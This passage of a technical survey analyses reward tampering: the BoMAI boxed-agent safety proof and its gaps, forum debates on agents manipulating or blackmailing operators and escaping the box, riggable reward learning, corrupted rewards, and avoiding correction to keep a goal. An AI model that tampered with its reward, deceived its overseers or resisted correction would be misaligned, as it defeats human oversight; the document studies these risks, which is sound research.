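where $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's policy, including the mentor's episodes. Fix an $\varepsilon$ small enough for the assumption. By Hutter's 2009 theorem, the MAP model eventually becomes $\varepsilon$-accurate and remains so, with probability 1. By Lemma 1 it eventually stops using more memory than $\mu$, with a probability close to 1. Now suppose that, after both of these have happened, a MAP model is not benign. It is $\varepsilon$-accurate, so by the assumption it uses more memory than $\mu$, which contradicts Lemma 1. Every MAP model from then on must therefore be benign.

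### The price of a small β

The theorem requires a sufficiently small $\beta$, and the proof of Lemma 1 allows us to work out how small. Suppose $\mu$ has $L$ cells and its rules have weight $p$. Since the weights $p_k$ add up to 1, the heavy models together have a weight proportional to at most $\beta^{L+1} + \beta^{L+2} + \dots$, so

$$\frac{w(\mu)}{w(\rho)} \ge \frac{p\,\beta^{L}}{\beta^{L+1}/(1-\beta)} = \frac{p\,(1-\beta)}{\beta}$$

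To keep the probability of failure below 1%, this ratio has to exceed 100. If the true program's rules take 30 bits to describe, so that $p$ = 2⁻³⁰, then $\beta$ has to be below about 9.3 × 10⁻¹².

At that value, each extra cell divides a model's weight by about 10¹¹, or 2^36.6. One bit of evidence doubles the odds between two models, so offsetting each extra cell takes 36.6 bits. Suppose a cruder model has equally simple rules but needs 1,000 fewer cells than the true model. The true model can then become the MAP model only after the data favour it over the cruder one by about 36,600 bits. If an average episode yields 10 bits in favour of the true model, that takes about 3,660 episodes.

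Neither part of the safety proof covers those episodes. Lemma 1 does not exclude the crude rival because it uses less memory than $\mu$, and the Space Requirements Assumption does not apply to it because it is inaccurate. The rival may or may not be benign.

Thirty bits is also a very optimistic length for a program that describes an operator and the world he returns from. The required penalty per cell, in bits, is roughly the length of the true program's rules plus the logarithm of $c$. With rules of 10,000 bits, the penalty is about 10,007 bits per cell, and the true program has to gain about 10 million bits on the same rival. Most of this penalty comes from the program's length, and tightening the failure bound from 1% to one in a million adds only 13.3 bits per cell. Since the designers don't know the true program, they can't calculate the $\beta$ they need.

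A severe penalty also weakens Theorem 1. Its bound on the mentor's episodes has $w(\mu)$ in the denominator, and $w(\mu)$ contains the factor $\beta^L$. With the 30-bit program, each cell that the true environment needs multiplies the bound by about 10¹¹. BoMAI may need far less help than the bound allows, but the bound is then too large to give practical assurance of that.

### What the Space Requirements Assumption takes for granted

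The assumption is about the physical world as well as memory. As the case $\nu = \mu$ showed, it can hold only if outside events cannot change the reward. The concrete and the vacuum stop information from leaving during an episode. Between episodes the door is open, and the security of the memory depends on the computer and the people with access to it. Cohen and colleagues specify a formally verified operating system with no connection to the outside world.

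The claim about memory is less secure than the intuition behind it, which compares a model of the room with a model of the same room plus the outside world. $\mu$ must predict the room correctly whatever the agent does, so its tape must be long enough for the most demanding situation that any sequence of actions could produce. A rival only has to predict correctly what follows from the agent's actual behaviour.

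Suppose $\mu$ needs 800 cells to model everything that happens and another 200 for an elaborate conversation that the agent never starts. A rival model could omit that conversation and use 50 cells to model a process outside the room. It would be $\varepsilon$-accurate but not benign, and it would need only 850 cells compared with 1,000 for $\mu$, so the assumption would be false. With the $\beta$ calculated above, the prior would favour the rival over $\mu$ by about 5,500 bits, and nothing the agent experienced would count against it. Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ would not help, because errors about untried actions do not count toward $\varepsilon$.

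BoMAI might still end up with a benign model in this case, because a model that ignored both the conversation and the outside world would need only 800 cells and would beat the other two. The intuition seems to support the weaker claim that the accurate model with the least memory is benign. A proof based on it would have to compare the dangerous models with that model instead of with the truth.

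The loose definition of a feature causes another difficulty. A model could give a reward of 1 after any answer that asks the operator to alter the memory when he gets home. Its rewards would match the feature "the typed score, or 1 if such a request has appeared on the screen", which depends on nothing outside the room. The model would therefore count as benign, yet an agent that planned with it would print the request. Lemma 1 would still exclude the model if it needed even one more cell than $\mu$ to remember the request.

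### Evidence from ten simulated environments

Cohen and colleagues looked for data on a simpler version of the assumption, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learners, as it stood on 3 September 2019. For each environment, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory, and the number of state variables as a stand-in for the environment's size. They excluded environments in which the agent sees raw pixels, which left ten.

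| Environment | Variables in the state | Width of the widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width generally rises with the number of variables, though the two walkers at the bottom differ in width by a factor of four despite having the same number. Cohen and colleagues say they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter" and offer the data mainly to show that researchers can test the assumption.

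The data bear only indirectly on the assumption. Several of these agents use methods such as DQN and A3C, which learn what to do without learning to predict the environment, so their networks are not world-models. Their programmers also chose the network widths without looking for the smallest network that would work. The ten environments are separate tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding an outside world to a room. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing an environment with a second one that contains it, but they found no data of that kind. Even that experiment would leave out the rival world-model that saves memory on situations the agent never meets.

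### How long the agent stays unsafe

Theorem 5 guarantees that every MAP model is benign after some episode $i_0$, but it gives no way to calculate $i_0$. A commenter on the forum asked Cohen for a bound, adding that even a single bad episode might be a disaster. Cohen replied that he had not yet thought this through carefully.

Cohen considered letting the mentor control the first $E$ episodes. In the draft under discussion, a large enough $E$ would have dealt with the models that the prior was supposed to exclude, and would have done so before BoMAI took its first action. But the mentor's episodes cannot make BoMAI accurate about its own behaviour, because it sees the results of that behaviour only once it is in control. A dangerous model in this later period would have to be mistaken, and Cohen compared the risk to that of a confused self-driving car. He could not think of a plausible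 example, but gave little weight to his failure to find one.

In the published paper, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that mentor episodes could quickly teach BoMAI that opening the door early ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. But this lesson doesn't distinguish the operator model from the record model, because the remaining rewards are 0 under both if the operator leaves early and nobody touches the memory.

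Most of the forum discussion concerned that earlier draft, whose prior penalized computing time instead of memory. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a theorem about the limit did not need a special prior. In his argument, BoMAI might adopt the record model and trick the operator into trying to alter the memory. If the attempt fails, the predicted reward does not arrive and the record model loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times before BoMAI stops trying.

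Cohen replied that he wanted a proof in which the agent can learn that dangerous plans fail without carrying them out. In his argument, predictions about untried actions become benign without any test. Christiano answered that many other troublesome models remained, and that the theorem excluded those only through the same kind of trial and error. Both points also hold for the published version. The memory penalty can remove some dangerous models that the agent would otherwise have to test, but the theorem still allows any finite number of bad episodes. Christiano's route of learning from failed attempts also works only if the attempts do fail, since a success would give the record model more weight.

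The largest prize awarded in the forum post, 120 dollars, went to Wei Dai for a different worry about the time before the limit. The shortest program that predicts the operator well might simulate a world in which intelligent beings evolve, and those beings might have their own reasons to predict him. They would keep their predictions accurate until the model had enough weight, then change them to influence our world through BoMAI's answers. Cohen objected that a program containing only the beings' prediction method would be faster than one that also contained the beings. Wei Dai replied that the method might take more bits to describe than the beings who invented it.

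Cohen eventually estimated a chance of about one in five that such models would dominate the draft's prior at some stage, and conceded the point because that was far too high. The published prior changes the argument but doesn't clearly settle it. Simulated beings would have to fit everything they used during an episode onto the short tape, but they would have unlimited memory between episodes, and the prior doesn't penalize computation time.

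### Persuading the operator

A benign model can still reward the wrong thing. A model in which reward depends on the operator's opinion is benign, because that opinion is a feature of the room, but it rewards persuasion as well as good work. Wei Dai asked Cohen whether the agent would hack the operator's mind to give itself maximum reward if it could, and Cohen said yes. Wei Dai therefore thought "benign" was too strong and suggested "unambitious", which is now in the paper's title.

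Cohen responded on the forum that people can correct this kind of failure, because an agent with no outside goals will not use a deceived operator to take over the world. The designers could add a second person who watches the operator for signs of hypnosis and can end the episode. If they found a convincing answer was wrong, they could send in better-informed operators and ask for the best argument against the next proposal.

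Wei Dai was more worried about ideas than hypnosis. He thought it more than 90% likely that some such manipulation would be the best strategy if the conversations were long enough. The operator might leave the conversations with a very persuasive and harmful view of the world and want to spread it, even though BoMAI had no incentive to cause this. Cohen replied that surprising outcomes are much less likely when nothing is optimizing for them. The lack of optimization makes a catastrophe less likely, but Cohen's argument does not give a probability, and nobody has experience of a superhumanly persuasive system to estimate one from.

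Another commenter argued that BoMAI was safe mainly because it could manipulate the operator, and so would never attempt anything harder. If the operator were very hard to fool, escaping the box would become relatively more attractive. Cohen disagreed, arguing that BoMAI is safe because it has no goals outside the box, which depends on the box being secure. The commenter's argument still applies if the box has a weakness.

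Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening damage in the outside world unless he gives it a high score. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing to carry it out after he leaves. But he would have to recognize every action that might serve the threat, including ones that look harmless.

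### The 2021 version

In the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues keep the two-phase machine, the Space Requirements Assumption and the Gym data, but specify the prior in full. In 2019 they had left the weights $p_k$ open, and the memory of a model was just the number of cells on its short tape. Now it is

$$\mathrm{Space} = \ell + \log_2 S$$

where $S$ is the number of internal states in the machine's table of rules. Doubling the number of states has the same effect as adding a cell, since the machine can remember one more yes-or-no fact by being in one half of its states or the other.

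The new definition closes a serious gap in the 2019 one, which let a model replace its short tape with a much larger set of states that recorded the same information. Any accurate model that was not benign would then have an equivalent version with no more cells than $\mu$, which would make the Space Requirements Assumption false. Under the new definition, moving information from the tape into the states does not reduce the space counted.

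The new prior gives each machine a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\mathrm{Space}}$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. Cohen and colleagues prove that this prior has finite entropy, as Theorem 1 requires.

It also makes the penalty in Lemma 1 much harsher, because models can now differ by a small fraction of a cell. A machine with 1,001 states uses only 0.0014 cells more than one with 1,000. If the true environment has 1,000 states, $\beta$ must be small enough for it to outweigh all the slightly larger machines despite that small difference. For a failure bound of 1%, the penalty must exceed 4,600 bits per full cell, before counting how many machines share the weight for 1,000 states. If 2¹⁰⁰⁰ machines share it, the penalty must be about 698,000 bits per cell. The lemma remains true in the limit, but it takes correspondingly more evidence for the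 true model to outweigh a crude one.

The 2021 paper also adds two variants that aim for correct answers instead of convincing ones. In one, two agents in the box debate a yes-or-no question, arguing for opposite answers. The operator decides who is right, and both agents lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The hope is that a clever opponent will expose a convincing but false argument. On the forum, Wei Dai had pointed out that this assumes the operator can safely keep reading both sides while one of them tries to manipulate him.

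The other variant has no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a future event and enters his probability that it will happen. A log later records whether it happened, and the agent tries to maximize the logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores −0.11 and a forecast of 0.5 scores −0.69, so the agent gains by telling him things that improve his forecasts. Cohen and colleagues have the agent predict the log without treating it as something its actions can affect, so that it sees no way to rig the results.

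The operator's forecast depends on the agent's actions, and it reaches the agent as a stored number, just as the score did. One model could follow the probability he typed and another the probability in memory, and the two would agree as long as nobody altered the record. The agent would also gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster if it could, so Cohen and colleagues keep this variant in the box as well.

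## Treating reward as evidence about something else

Most of the agents described so far try to maximize the number they receive, so what they pursue depends on what determines that number. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that instead tries to maximize a utility function it doesn't know, and treats rewards, like everything else it observes, as evidence about which function is the right one. He calls such agents value learners and says they can learn any utility function, provided that their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. Most of the difficulties with the proposal come from this requirement.

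### A prior over utility functions

A utility function $U$ takes a complete history and returns a number for how good it was. The agent starts with a weight on each candidate function, and it values a policy by

$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_{h'} P^\pi_\xi(h' \mid h) \sum_U P(U \mid h')\, U(h')$$

where $h'$ runs over the complete histories that could follow. For each one, the agent works out what it would then believe about the right utility function, and averages the utilities using those beliefs as weights. If the candidate functions ignore the reward signal itself, a reward matters only through what it reveals about them.

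In the typed-score example, suppose the operator wants either short answers or long ones, and the agent considers these equally likely. Each answer is worth 1 if it is the kind he wants and 0 otherwise. The agent will give ten answers, and the operator scores only the first, with a 1 or a 0. The stored score reflects what he wants 90% of the time.

The agent prints a short answer and reads the score. Whatever the score is, the agent is now 90% sure which kind of answer he wants, and it prints that kind nine more times. The first answer has an expected utility of 0.5 and the other nine have 0.9 each, for a total of 8.6.

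Now suppose the agent overwrites the score with a 1 before reading it, and knows that it has done so. The cell would then hold a 1 whichever kind of answer the operator wanted, so the agent would learn nothing from reading it. The agent's ten answers would be worth 0.5 each, or 5 in total. That is 3.6 less than if it had left the record alone, because overwriting the score destroys the only evidence the agent was going to get.

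This depends on the rule for $P(U \mid h')$. Suppose the designers wrote a careless rule that takes a stored 1 after a short answer to mean a 90% chance that the operator wants short answers, however the 1 got there. The agent can then overwrite the score to make sure it ends up with that 90% belief, which makes ten short answers worth 9. That is more than 8.6, so it tampers. The two agents have the same prior and formula, and differ only in how they interpret the cell.

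An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn how its reward comes about because it receives the reward, but it never receives the utility. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can't learn from data how the evidence depends on the right utility function, so the designers have to specify that relationship.

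I think this is the most important difference from reward maximization. One benefit is that a memory fault that would nearly eliminate the operator model is only bad evidence to a value learner. No observation can show that the utility "really" followed the memory cell. The drawback is that, for the same reason, no observation can correct a careless rule.

Even a value learner with a good rule has an incentive to make its evidence informative, which its designers may dislike. Everitt and colleagues point out that it might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about his preferences.

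### Learning that the agent can rig

The careless rule is an example of a general problem, in which agents influence the selection of their own values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studied this problem, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes it. The reward functions in the 2020 paper score complete histories, so they play the same role as Dewey's utility functions. A learning process is any rule that gives $P(R \mid h)$, the probability of each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$.

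A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over its uncertainty, is the same whatever policy it follows:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

The same must hold from any point partway through. Under the careless rule, the expected final weight on "short answers" is 0.5 if the agent leaves the score alone and 0.9 if it overwrites it, so the process is riggable. Under the careful rule, the expected weight is 0.5 in both cases.

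A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history merely reveals which environment the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who decides by asking one parent. If the child knows that the parents agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the choice of parent can change the answer but not its probability, so the process is unriggable but influenceable. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing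 whom to ask.

They turned the story into a small grid and trained agents in it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The father is closer than the mother. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career a probability of one half. For comparison, they trained a "counterfactual" agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, which they took to be the correct goal.

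| What the agent believes about the parents | Kind of process | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Their answers are independent | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
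| Both say doctor | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the last case, the standard agent knows what either parent would say but avoids asking, because the money still counts for half of 10 as long as it hasn't asked. In the case above that, it walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing the answer changes its goal. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

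An agent can behave badly even if its learning process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is supposed to win for its side. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two possible goals, a white win and a black win. The process is unriggable because the chance that the program ends up with the goal of a white win is one half either way. But after the swap, the program only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

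Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour. This result offers limited reassurance, because it applies to the chess program too. The counterpart reproduces the behaviour by assigning strange mixtures of the original reward functions to different environments. We therefore can't tell from a process being uninfluenceable whether it relies on the environmental facts the designers had in mind.

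Their remedy is to define the goal by a counterfactual. An agent told to maximize "the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction is instead "the reward that someone would have written if we had not turned you on". In the typed-score example, the goal could be the standard that the operator would have set if the computer had printed only harmless default answers. The agent would then need a reliable way to work out what would have happened, and it might ignore a genuine correction that the operator would not have made in the imagined case.

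Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. They also note that "asking a parent" needs a definition of "asking" and of "parent". Those definitions must refer to something the program can detect, so the choice between a person's answer and the record of that answer comes up again.

### When rewards can be false

Even if the designers have set the goal correctly, so that the agent pursues the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence, it still has to work out when that evidence is false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem by giving every state a true reward and an observed one, with a corruption function that turns the first into the second. It measures an agent by its regret, which is how far its total true reward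 falls short of the best possible.

One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings could both be right, or they could both be reversed. If the robot spends a fraction $p$ of its $t$ steps in the shower, its regret is $(1-p)t$ if the readings are right and $pt$ if they are reversed. One of these is at least $t/2$. The largest possible regret is $t$, so no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum.

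Their no-free-lunch theorem extends this to any set of states, as long as the agent considers every true reward function and every corruption function possible. The proof again pairs each world with one that has true rewards of $1 - \dot R$ and produces the same observations, so a policy's total true rewards in the two worlds always add up to $t$.

That theorem assumes extreme ignorance, so it isn't very surprising. The next result is more troubling for value learning. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states, let the agent reach any state and stay there, and make high true rewards plentiful. Even then, in some classes of environments, an agent that maximizes expected true reward does as badly in the worst case as one that maximizes observed reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, both can lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. The value learner settles on the state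 that looks best given its prior, and in the worst case that state is corrupt. The worst case may not be typical, though, and an agent whose prior matches the real pattern of corruption would do much better on average.

The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a high reward observed in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, and call this decoupled feedback.

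Suppose the robot knows that at most one of the two rooms gives false readings, and that true rewards are 0 or 1. With ordinary feedback, it sees a 0 in the kitchen and a 1 in the shower. Both readings could be right, the kitchen could really be worth 1, or the shower could really be worth 0. With decoupled feedback, it gets a reading for both rooms while standing in each. If it gets 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower both times, it can be sure those are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both rooms to give false readings.

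In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, the correct readings outnumber the false ones. With three corrupt states, for example, observing from seven states is enough. The proof's bound on the learning time is finite but very large, because the agent in the proof moves at random. With ten states, four actions and at most five expected steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

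With decoupled feedback, the typed-score agent's operator might read a description of an overwritten memory cell and score it 0 while the real cell is intact. The agent then has evidence against tampering without having tampered. But this works only if corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about. It fails if the operator is wrong about some kind of answer, because the operator will be wrong about it wherever the agent is. The designers also have to tell the agent in advance which states are safe, or how many are corrupt.

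### Judging plans by the current reward function

Some systems use a program to compute the reward from a description of the world. Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an agent can tamper with such a system. It can change the program or the program's input.

A standard agent predicts the rewards it will receive in the future, so it gains by replacing the program with one that always returns the maximum. The remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. When the agent plans at step $k$, it imagines future states and scores them with the program as it stands at step $k$:

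$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the version of the program in use at that step. A plan to change the program at step 5 no longer gains anything from the change itself.

Their example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the program initially rewards rocks. A user corrects the program if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain tiles. An optimal standard agent sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that uses the current program can go wrong differently. If it considers that changing the program would change its later actions, it avoids the user to protect its present goal and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its present goal would govern all its later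 actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds.

None of this prevents the agent from tampering with its input. In a second grid, the program counts the diamonds in the agent's camera image, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. The current program, unchanged, gives a very high score to an imagined future full of fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bill Hibbard to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the image. An agent that taped up the pictures can still know where the real diamonds are. The proposal requires a program that interprets those beliefs correctly and observations that at some point reveal the real diamonds.

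The typed-score example has no such program, because the operator does the scoring and can't score every future the agent imagines. The designers could train a program on his past scores, and overwriting future scores would then gain the agent nothing. But if the training data include the content of the memory cell, a program that follows the cell fits them as well as one that follows the operator, and it would give a high score to an imagined future in which the cell holds a 1. Planning with the current reward function determines which version of the function the agent uses, but not which feature of the world that function follows.

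### Human behaviour as evidence

Perhaps the designers should drop scores altogether. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what a person wants from their actions. An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, makes this a joint task. The person and the machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is.

Some researchers argue that such a machine has no reason to corrupt its evidence, since its goal is to learn the truth. Everitt and colleagues gave a counterexample in 2017. The machine can stay in either of two states, and it watches a person act to learn which one he prefers. In the second state, it always sees him take the action that tends to keep them there. This could mean that he likes the second state. It could also mean that he prefers the first, that his actions are less effective than the machine would otherwise think,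 and that its sensor misreads them in the second state. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the machine assigns a low probability to sensor faults, it concludes that he likes the second state and stays there permanently, even if he hates it.

The construction is more elaborate than the shower example, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that these machines may therefore be less vulnerable than reward maximizers. But the same ambiguity arises, because the machine observes the person's behaviour through sensor data.

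Suppose the operator files the answers he finds useful and deletes the rest, and the computer logs what he does. To learn from the log, the agent needs a rule linking the entries to his wishes. A common choice is to assume that he pursues his goal roughly rationally. This assumption doesn't cover entries the agent forged, as Everitt and colleagues note of tampered data in general. If the agent applies the rule to forged entries anyway, it is using the careless rule on a log instead of a score, and it can write entries that make an easily satisfied goal look likely.

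Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that approximate solutions to assistance games have a failure mode analogous to the one in the camera example. An exact solution would avoid it, because a machine with a perfect account of how people's actions reach its sensors would have no reason to forge them. But nobody knows how to write down that account, and, as with utility in general, the machine can't check it against the goal itself.

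### Means mistaken for ends

Reward learning can also fail when every record is intact. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts with the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, which makes them a terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake. Or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, which makes them an instrumental goal, a means to something else. An assistant that can't tell which is true will either cook more vegetables or look for healthier ice cream.

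The usual method of learning rewards from comparisons shows a person two short stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within each stretch, but people also consider where each stretch leads. Marklund and colleagues model a person who adds the value of the final state to these rewards. This value is the future reward expected from that state under the best policy, relative to the average. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns this value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function.

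They show with a three-state example that this can be disastrous, even though it rewards progress and so might seem harmless or even useful. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, reaches a terminal goal with a large reward $M$, and returns to the common state. Suppose $M$ is 100 and the agent takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible.

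Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. The full cycle then earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward stays there permanently and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

The failure requires a stepping stone where the agent can linger and a valuable goal that it can't reach often. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to the key. They prove the failure only for their three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. But the operator could easily create the same conditions by giving high scores to promising outlines. An agent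 might then write outlines indefinitely and never write the report, without touching the memory cell or deceiving anyone.

### Optimizing less

The 2022 article also reviews several approaches that might avoid tampering without first settling what reward means. They limit the agent's planning or replace it with something else.

A myopic agent counts only a few future rewards, and in the camera example tampering was worthwhile only for an agent that looked far enough ahead. Myopia therefore protects against schemes that take a long time to produce reward, but the designers have to know how long the fastest effective scheme takes. BoMAI combines a short horizon with a sealed room for this reason. A short horizon also rules out much of the long-term work people might want an advanced agent to do.

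Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the single best option with a random choice among good ones. Everitt and colleagues (2017) analyse an agent that explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Under their assumptions about plentiful reward, and with a well-chosen threshold, its regret per step is at most

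$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\right)^2$$

where $q/|\mathcal{S}|$ is the largest possible fraction of corrupt states. If that is 0.1%, the regret is at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the two agents that always choose what looks best. The guarantee comes from counting. If an agent had thousands of commands that alter the memory cell and only a few dozen good answers, most of its random choices would be tampering.

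In 2020, Cohen and Hutter described a pessimistic agent that applies risk aversion by judging each policy by its worst result across a set of plausible world-models. Suppose the set contains the operator model and the record model. Neglecting work to overwrite the cell gets 0 under the operator model, while honest work gets 0.8 under both, so the agent works honestly. But if it can do good work and also secretly overwrite the cell, the worst result is still 0.8, and it has no reason to prefer honest work alone. To have one, it needs a plausible model in which overwriting the cell is harmful. It also loses the protection of the operator model if a visible memory fault makes that model too improbable to stay in the set.

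An imitator predicts what a person would do and does that, rather than planning for reward. Its training data are also records that someone could corrupt, but the imitator has no plan that a corrupted record would help. In *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitation learner would probably not cause human extinction, and they reply to six arguments that it might. Most of those arguments involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking over its behaviour to pursue its own goals, a scenario Cohen and Hutter consider implausible. Wei Dai's worry about simulated beings in BoMAI's models has much the same form. The main drawback of imitation is that a faithful imitator of a person is not much better than that person at choosing what to do, although it could be faster and cheaper.

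### Safe in the limit, or by a certain date

Cohen argued in a forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, that even if someone correctly specified what counts as evidence about human values, we could not prove that an agent learning from that evidence would be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. An agent that can learn almost any utility function could presumably learn, from some sequence of observations, that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a positive probability that they produce exactly that sequence.

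The probability may be very small. If the sequence required 50 particular bits to flip, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, the probability would be 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. Cohen said he was willing to take this risk. He wanted to know what designers should try to prove if lifetime safety cannot be guaranteed. He thought safety in the limit seemed attainable, because bits flip rarely enough in the long run for a competent value learner to handle.

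One commenter objected to the title because a result can fall between certainty and a guarantee about the limit, such as a bound that holds by a given time with a given probability. He expected such bounds to exist for value learners, at least in environments where the next step depends only on the current state, but he had not looked up the results. For an agent that must do well in general environments, he thought guarantees about the limit were probably the best available.

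Another commenter described Delegative Reinforcement Learning, a design that already has a bound of this kind. At each step, the agent either acts or lets an advisor act for it, and it acts only when it is confident enough that the advisor might have taken the same action. The proof assumes that the advisor never falls into a trap or enters a state where the input channels are compromised, and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Under these assumptions, the agent's expected utility comes close to the best possible as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. A later version tolerates a small chance that the advisor makes a serious mistake.

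In the typed-score example, if the advisor would never overwrite the memory cell and the agent has judged him correctly, the agent won't overwrite it either. This holds even if the agent hasn't worked out whether reward depends on the operator or the cell. But the agent has to generalize from the advisor's past behaviour to situations he has never faced, and the commenter's bound grows with the number of hypotheses the agent considers about him and the environment.

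## Whether trained networks learn to pursue the reward source

A Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses about its reward and a weight for each, so we can ask which one it will come to favour. A neural network has no such list, only a large set of numbers that training adjusts and that together turn an input into a probability for each possible action. Training might give the network something like the operator model or the record model, or the network might learn to produce good answers without representing reward at all. We can't tell which from the convergence theorems, because they assume that the hypotheses are there from the start.

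### What a reward does to a network

Developers often train networks with policy-gradient methods. The simplest, called REINFORCE, makes this change after an action $a$ that earned a reward $r$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of the network's adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The last factor is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes action $a$ more probable after history $h$. The reward determines only how far to move in that direction. The training algorithm receives the reward, but the network itself may never receive it as an input.

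The hardware fault that nearly eliminated the operator model for a Bayesian agent would have much less effect on a network trained with a policy-gradient algorithm. The algorithm would use the stored 1 to make the poor answer slightly more probable next time, but nothing in its formula would lead the network to conclude anything about memory cells.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with reward does not produce a reward optimizer by default. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

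Turner imagines a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognize rubbish and pick it up. Much later, the robot learns what the button does. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button, since training has never strengthened a decision to seek button presses.

Turner's argument relies on limited exploration. Suppose an untrained network has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of running the command that overwrites the memory cell. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance that it ever runs the command is only about 1%, and training can't strengthen an action the network never takes. Textbook theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume that the agent tries everything, but Turner objects that a real agent would soon destroy itself that way.

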